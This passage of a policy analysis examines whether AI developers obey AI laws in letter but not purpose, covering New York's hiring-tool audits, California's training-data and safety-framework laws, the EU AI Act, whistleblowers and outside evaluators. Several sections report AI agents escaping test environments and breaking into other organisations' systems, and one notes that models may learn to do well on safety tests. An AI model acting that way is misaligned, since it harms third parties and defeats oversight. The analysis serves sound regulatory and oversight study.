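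Otherwise the department mostly waited for complaints. Few applicants know that software has scored them, and fewer could tell whether the law covered that software. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, added that the department lacked expertise in AI and discrimination and had received no new enforcement resources when the law passed.

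The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because null compliance would leave little evidence of whether most employers obeyed the law or hardly any did. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm works on bias audits, the department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The first two steps would have revealed the most about what silent employers were doing.

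According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In August, however, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still treated the Comptroller's audit as the main news about Local Law 144. It is reasonable to expect tougher enforcement of this law, but so far that is only an expectation.

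Connecticut has chosen a different trade-off in its rules on hiring tools, which take effect in October 2027. The rules cover a tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so they would probably apply to the employer that gives a score a third of the weight. However, they require notices but no bias audit. Applicants should find out more often that an employer uses such a tool, but they won't learn whether it is biased.

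### Training data in California

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It applies to systems released since 2022 that are available in the state. Developers must state where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic (machine-generated) data.

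California's AB 2013 doesn't say how detailed the summary of training data must be. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the state's attorney general had issued no guidance when the law took effect. The law also has no enforcement provision of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to use the state's general law against unfair competition.

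OpenAI and Anthropic both published summaries. Sokhansanj found both general, especially OpenAI's. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They found OpenAI's and Google's summaries brief and vague and Anthropic's the most detailed, but none specific enough. Anthropic's example suggests that its competitors could probably have written more without giving away trade secrets, though their data may be more sensitive in ways outsiders can't see.

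Much of the vagueness comes from the law itself. Shen and colleagues distinguish between describing a dataset and giving people some form of access to it. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on a particular book needs at least a way to ask whether the book is in the dataset. AB 2013 requires only descriptions, so a developer could comply fully and honestly without revealing whether it used the book. People also can't reliably check a description by questioning the finished model, because a model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it.

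It is unclear whether these summaries meet all three conditions for hostile compliance. They arguably comply with the statute's wording, since "high-level" allows general descriptions. They do little for copyright holders, but the provision requires so little that it is hard to say they defeat its purpose. There is also no public evidence of what the companies intended, and haste, caution about trade secrets and a vague statute would explain the summaries just as well. The case for hostile compliance would be much stronger if the attorney general published guidance on what a summary must contain and a company still left a two-paragraph version online.

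### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the law to court three days before it came into force. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On this view, forced disclosure takes property without compensation. xAI also argued that the law compels speech and is unconstitutionally vague.

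In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The decision means only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the court did not declare the law constitutional.

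xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in May. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from a policy group that supports the law, expected a ruling before the end of the year. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief from July, which argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about these systems.

xAI's competitors have published thin summaries, and the strength of xAI's trade-secret claim depends on whether California accepts them. If the state accepts a page as general as OpenAI's, the law forces little disclosure and the claim loses most of its force. If it requires more detail, the law becomes more useful, but xAI's claim becomes stronger. xAI also has a fair point about timing, because the law covers models released before it existed, when developers had more reason to expect that their data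 would stay private.

By suing, xAI is openly trying to change or remove the rule. A company can do that while obeying the rule in full, so suing is not hostile compliance. But if the court accepted xAI's argument about compelled speech, companies could use it against the disclosure duties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Sokhansanj explains.

### Training data in the EU

The EU AI Act requires a similar summary from developers of general-purpose models, but they must use a six-page template that the AI Office published in July 2025. The template has separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from the web, user data and synthetic data. For scraped material, larger developers must list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. This requirement is much more specific than anything in AB 2013, although the owner of a small website would probably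 still not find their site on the list.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by that date in 2025. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for every public summary of the content used to train general-purpose AI models and had found five by 12 January 2026 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models since the template for these summaries appeared.

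Silence is stronger evidence of non-compliance here than in New York, because anyone can see that a company offers a general-purpose model in the EU. A developer might argue that an updated model is still the old one and has until 2027. That would be a hostile reading if the update were a new model under an old name. A developer that has published no summary for a plainly new model can't argue this and is in breach. In the earlier model of when hostile compliance benefits a firm, the chance of an AI Office fine was zero for the first year, so a company that waited saved effort and risked very little. The count of five dates from that year, so it is poor evidence of how the same companies behave now that they can be fined.

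Blankvoort and colleagues also built a checklist of 242 measures for judging the summaries. It separates "good faith" documents, in which the developer has filled in every field with evident care, from "bad faith" ones with blank or ambiguous answers. The checklist is a good way to tell whether a summary is useful, but a document cannot show whether its developer acted in good faith. A small laboratory that kept poor records would leave the same gaps as a large one that was hiding something. Blankvoort and colleagues also note that developers may not understand what a good summary requires.

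### The Code of Practice and safety frameworks

In 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI did more than the law demands by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The Commission gave firms an incentive to sign by promising signatories a simpler way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Neither choice is hostile compliance, because a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. Refusing does make a company's conduct harder to judge, since there are fewer public promises to check it against. xAI's refusal also fits its lawsuit in California,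 which suggests a consistent objection to rules about training data more than a tactic for one jurisdiction.

California's SB 53 required large developers to have safety frameworks from January 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework to comply with the law, covering risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish under SB 53, as well as details that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

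Those rules are sensible, but they can bring back null compliance in another form. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking ability, but the developer redacts the level from the published version. The developer then releases a model that scored 60%, without extra safeguards. It kept its promise if the redacted level is 70%, but broke the law if the level is 50%. Outsiders could read both the published framework and the test result and still not know whether the developer complied. The attorney general could find out by obtaining the full version, but would first need a reason to ask for it.

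### When tests of AI agents reach real systems

The research exemption in the EU AI Act became a practical question in 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argued that the exemption puts such tests outside the Act. In October The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the European Commission had asked the two companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month. These reports don't establish that either company broke the law.

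The lawyers' argument looks weak if it rests on the exemption for scientific research, because a company that sells its models would struggle to show that it developed them solely for research. Yew and colleagues mention a comparable exemption in US patent law for experimental use, which several defendants have unsuccessfully invoked for profitable work.

The Act's separate exclusion for testing before release fits an unreleased model better, but it doesn't cover real-world testing. The dispute would therefore be about whether the agent's accidental escape makes the test a real-world one. A company could argue that it planned a laboratory test and that an accident doesn't change what kind of test it was. The Commission could answer that the organisations affected were real. If the model was already on sale, this exclusion would help little, and the developer's duties to reduce serious risks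 and report serious incidents could apply.

So the companies would have at least an arguable case on the wording, depending on which models were involved. It is harder to say whether their reading fits the Act's purpose. Leaving hacked organisations without the Act's protection seems at odds with the aim of a safety law. But the Act is also meant to encourage developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, and the exemption exists so that research can go ahead without involving a regulator at every step.

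The knowledge condition has the least evidence. An agent's escape from a test environment suggests poor containment, and both companies disclosed what had happened. An argument from outside lawyers doesn't show that either company designed its tests around the exemption. The evidence would be stronger if a company kept running similar tests with the same weak containment after the first break-in and relied on the exemption to avoid fixing it.

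## How far the enforcement record carries over to AI laws

Yew and colleagues begin their study of the AI Act with a line from the legal scholar Julie Cohen: "Power interprets regulation as damage, and routes around it." As a prediction about AI laws, this depends on three premises:

1. Large technology firms have often complied in a hostile way when a rule threatened their revenue.
2. AI laws threaten developers' revenue, or the speed at which they can release models.
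3. Regulators are no better at detecting and punishing hostile compliance under AI laws than under the older ones.

If all three are true, AI developers will probably treat AI laws much as Apple and Meta treated the DMA.

### Whether the known cases are typical

The known cases are a biased sample, partly because few people write about rules that firms quietly obeyed. Even Apple and Google sometimes gave in quickly. Google introduced a "reject all" button within four months of its French fine, and Apple accepted Japan's app store law with little resistance.

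But these concessions cost the companies little, or came after they had lost the same argument elsewhere. The companies resisted for years when a rule threatened a large source of income and its wording was open to dispute, as with Apple's commissions. The premise therefore holds for very large firms in that position. Some AI developers are the same firms, since Google and Meta both build general-purpose models and Elon Musk controls both X and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have a much shorter history with regulators, and Apple's conduct is weak evidence of how they would behave.

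### What AI laws cost developers

Most duties under AI laws require documents, tests and reports, which are cheap for a large company to produce, and none threatens a source of revenue comparable to Apple's commissions.

Delaying a release is much more expensive. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €10 billion, and its next model will earn a profit of €200 million a month. Proper testing would postpone the release by two months, so skipping it gains the developer up to €400 million. The maximum fine under the AI Act would be 3% of turnover, or €300 million, so the developer could still come out €100 million ahead even if it were certain to be fined. If a quarter of the profit comes from the EU, losing that market for two months would cancel the remaining €100 million. The power to restrict a model is therefore probably a better deterrent than the fine, although using it would also hurt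 European customers.

A delay sets a developer back further when AI is progressing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. At twice the speed, a developer loses as much progress in a three-month delay as it previously did in six months.

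Developers sometimes accept delay. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. But a company that slows down voluntarily chooses when and by how much, and may resent a regulator's timetable. A delay also does a company less harm if every competitor has to wait too. The motive for hostile compliance is therefore strongest where a duty can delay one company's release but not its competitors', or force it to publish something valuable.

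### Who would notice

The channels that exposed hostile compliance in the past work unevenly for AI.

| Channel | Data protection and platform law | AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals and business users | Many stood to earn money from proper compliance | Some for copyright and documentation, very few for safety |
| Outside tests | Anyone could load a website or search an archive | Anyone can test a released model, but not an unreleased one |
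| Take-up figures | Showed whether people used a remedy | Rarely apply, because most duties offer users no choice |
| Internal documents | Came from lawsuits, leaks and investigations | Regulators can request them, but there have been few lawsuits |
| Enforcement statistics | Covered thousands of cases | Hardly any cases yet |

The biggest difference is that AI safety duties have no complainants quite like Apple's rivals Epic and Spotify. Both companies stood to earn more if Apple complied properly, so they studied its terms and told the Commission what was wrong. A developer that tests a model carelessly puts the public at risk, but most people will never be harmed and have no reason to hire a lawyer.

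Accidents are also a poor guide to compliance when they are rare. Suppose a developer that tests carefully has a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident each year, and careless testing doubles that to 2%. After ten years, the careful developer has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless one has an 82% chance, so a clean decade would hardly help anyone tell them apart.

That leaves outsiders with the developer's documents. From these, they can see whether a safety framework exists and what the developer promises in it, but a risk assessment that staff wrote only to satisfy a regulator can look the same as a sincere one.

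Some people do have a stake in whether developers comply with particular duties. Authors and publishers want to know whether developers trained models on their work. Companies that build products on someone else's model need accurate documentation. Rival developers would understand the technical evidence best, but many use similar methods and might not want to attract questions about their own. Victims of break-ins by AI agents also have a stake. Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, had good reason to find out what happened.

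### The AI Office's powers and staff

The AI Office gained legal powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) adds that the Commission can interview a company's staff and cut off its access to the EU market. A company can also be fined for giving the office incorrect or misleading information. A developer that publishes a vague summary may therefore still have to answer exact questions in private.

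The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. That took three weeks, about as long as the Commission took to open its first DMA cases, though a request for information is a much smaller step than a formal case. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Before August, Mätzler had found the office very cooperative.

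It is less clear whether the office has enough staff. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that wields the new powers. McNeil reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These figures may cover different teams, and some probably overlap.

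Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the number of officials working on the EU AI Act from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

The office's 36 officials might be enough to watch the most capable models, because so few companies make them. With ten such developers, the office would have three or four officials for each, far more than a data protection authority has for each firm it oversees. But those officials would have to question hundreds of specialists about systems that only the developer fully knows. They would also need to know what to ask about, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had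 learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

National authorities, which enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was.

Enforcers also face political pressure. McNeil reports that recent EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has acknowledged Washington's opposition to international AI rules but says the EU will keep enforcing its own. The Commission still fined Google in July, so the pressure is more a reason to expect smaller or slower penalties than to expect none.

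The maximum penalties under SB 53 and under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are also well below the DMA's. But the Commission's DMA fines have been nowhere near that law's maximum, so its willingness to impose the AI Act's maximum may matter more than how high that maximum is.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

A developer's staff know which tests it ran and which it left out. The AI Office has a confidential reporting tool for them, and the AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive forbids retaliation, and an employer that dismisses someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason.

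The directive is unusually well suited to hostile compliance because it protects people who report acts that "defeat the object or the purpose of the rules", as well as unlawful acts. An employee could therefore report a scheme that met the Act's wording while defeating its purpose. But many employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where they would struggle to enforce a European employment right.

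California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Other engineers would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A report about lawful hostile compliance would be protected under SB 53 only if the employee reasonably believed that the compliance created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

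On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts.

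The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

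OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss people who reveal secrets, even to an evaluator it invited. Either way, the remaining staff may be more careful about what they tell METR. SB 53 may not protect them if they talk to METR, because its list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include outside evaluators.

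### Outside evaluators

An evaluator with access to a company can learn things that no outside test would reveal. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks in 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

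The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

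That is a reasonable aim, and a regulator worried about a race between developers might share it. But the redactions leave readers unable to check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different evaluator could have reached a different view.

Greater access seems to have led to more redaction. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a report Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

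METR's access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

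Anthropic's public statement was defensible, especially since the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the statement gave readers less reason to worry than the private version did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The case shows that a carefully worded disclosure can be accurate and still omit the most useful information, though it isn't evidence of hostile compliance with a law.

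METR has also criticised a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic still chooses which evaluators to let in. It has signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but a pledge is easier to abandon than a legal duty. X changed auditors after a critical report, which shows the risk of letting an audited firm choose its auditor.

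### What makes AI companies different

Regulators can watch a handful of leading AI developers much more closely than thousands of websites. Several of these developers have made detailed public promises that critics can check against their conduct. Many of their staff joined because they worry about AI's dangers, and may object if a safety test becomes a formality. Business customers want to know whether a model is safe to build on. Investors are a less reliable check because they may fear a scandal but also reward speed.

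AI regulators, however, have to deal with products that change faster and technical questions that are harder. The Commission took 13 months to decide its quickest DMA cases. In that time, an AI developer could replace the model under investigation. The commission Apple charged app developers was public, whereas an AI developer can keep its most capable model and the tests on it inside the company.

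Hostile compliance will probably be harder to detect for safety duties than it was under the DMA, and about as easy to detect for copyright and consumer disclosure duties. The case for expecting it is therefore strong for safety duties and weak for the other two.

### What scholars conclude, and proposals for better laws

Yew and colleagues expect AI companies to repeat old patterns. They cite work by the scholar Sandra Wachter on ambiguities and enforcement gaps in the AI Act, as well as precedents such as a car that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck, a category with milder environmental rules. Such precedents are most convincing where a law has a clear boundary, like the Act's compute threshold. They are weaker evidence about a duty to assess risk, which has no boundary that a firm can measure and stay just outside.

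Cotra, who works at METR, thinks talk of auditing AI companies is "putting the cart before the horse". Companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone could verify or refute, and their training may have taught models to do well on the tests. If Cotra is right, comparisons with platform law can mislead. The Commission could check whether X's archive contained an ad because people broadly agreed on what an archive should do, but there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A developer could therefore test badly in good faith, and a regulator would struggle to distinguish that from hostile compliance.

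In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes most technology-specific laws, arguing that legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop, that large companies shape the rules meant to constrain them, and that the rules then become outdated. Dickinson says general laws on fraud, contracts and injury can be used instead, because new technology does not change what counts as fraud or harm.

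General law leaves less room to exploit a technical definition, and a ban on deception can cover a misleading safety report. But a lawsuit over an injury comes after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. General law is therefore a better replacement for some disclosure rules than for duties meant to prevent catastrophes.

Several improvements follow from the weaknesses in detection:

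- Regulators could see what the public cannot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. The AI Office could probably request the redacted evidence under its existing powers, if it needed the evidence to assess compliance.
- Legislators could protect staff who speak to an approved evaluator, and let a regulator choose that evaluator. A levy on developers could pay for the work.
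- Developers could have to state in advance what test result would make them delay a release. This would give evaluators a definite claim to check, as Cotra wants.
- The EU could extend periodic penalties to general-purpose models, so that prolonging a case became expensive.

The choice of evaluator probably matters most, because the other choices depend on a competent evaluator who can examine the evidence without needing the company's goodwill. METR already gives the AI Office technical help, but it also relies on developers for access to their models, and few organisations have similar expertise.

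### What to expect from each type of duty

The estimates below are judgements rather than calculations. They give the chance that at least one leading AI developer will engage in hostile compliance by the end of 2029, whether or not anyone proves it.

| Type of duty | Example | Chance | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Summarising training data | 90% | High |
| Process | Keeping and following a safety framework | 75% | Moderate |
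| Testing | Checking a model for dangerous abilities | 60% | Low |
| Outcome | Preventing a model from producing banned images | 30% | Low |

Disclosure duties are the easiest to satisfy with an unhelpful document. Developers can defend vague wording by citing trade secrets or security, often with some justification. The estimate would fall if regulators rejected the first uninformative summaries and published examples of good ones. Incident reports are a partial exception, since a victim outside the company may reveal what the company left out.

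A developer subject to process duties can hold the required meetings and sign the required assessments without letting them affect its decisions. It is hard to prove that the developer knew the process had no effect. The best evidence would be a series of serious internal warnings that never delayed or changed a release.

How companies will comply with testing requirements is harder to predict. Developers have their own reasons to find dangerous behaviour, and many employees would notice if the tests were a sham. Companies will be most tempted to weaken testing just before a major release, when they could choose easier tests or finish the difficult ones after the release. They are much less likely to falsify results, which would be a concealed breach.

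Outcome duties give firms the least room to follow a law's wording while defeating its purpose. From December 2026, for example, the EU bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and outsiders can test for that. A developer could still install a filter that it knows users can easily avoid, then argue that it took reasonable precautions. For rare catastrophes, though, regulators may not be able to detect a breach of an outcome duty until the harm is done, so legislators will still need the duties that are easier to game.
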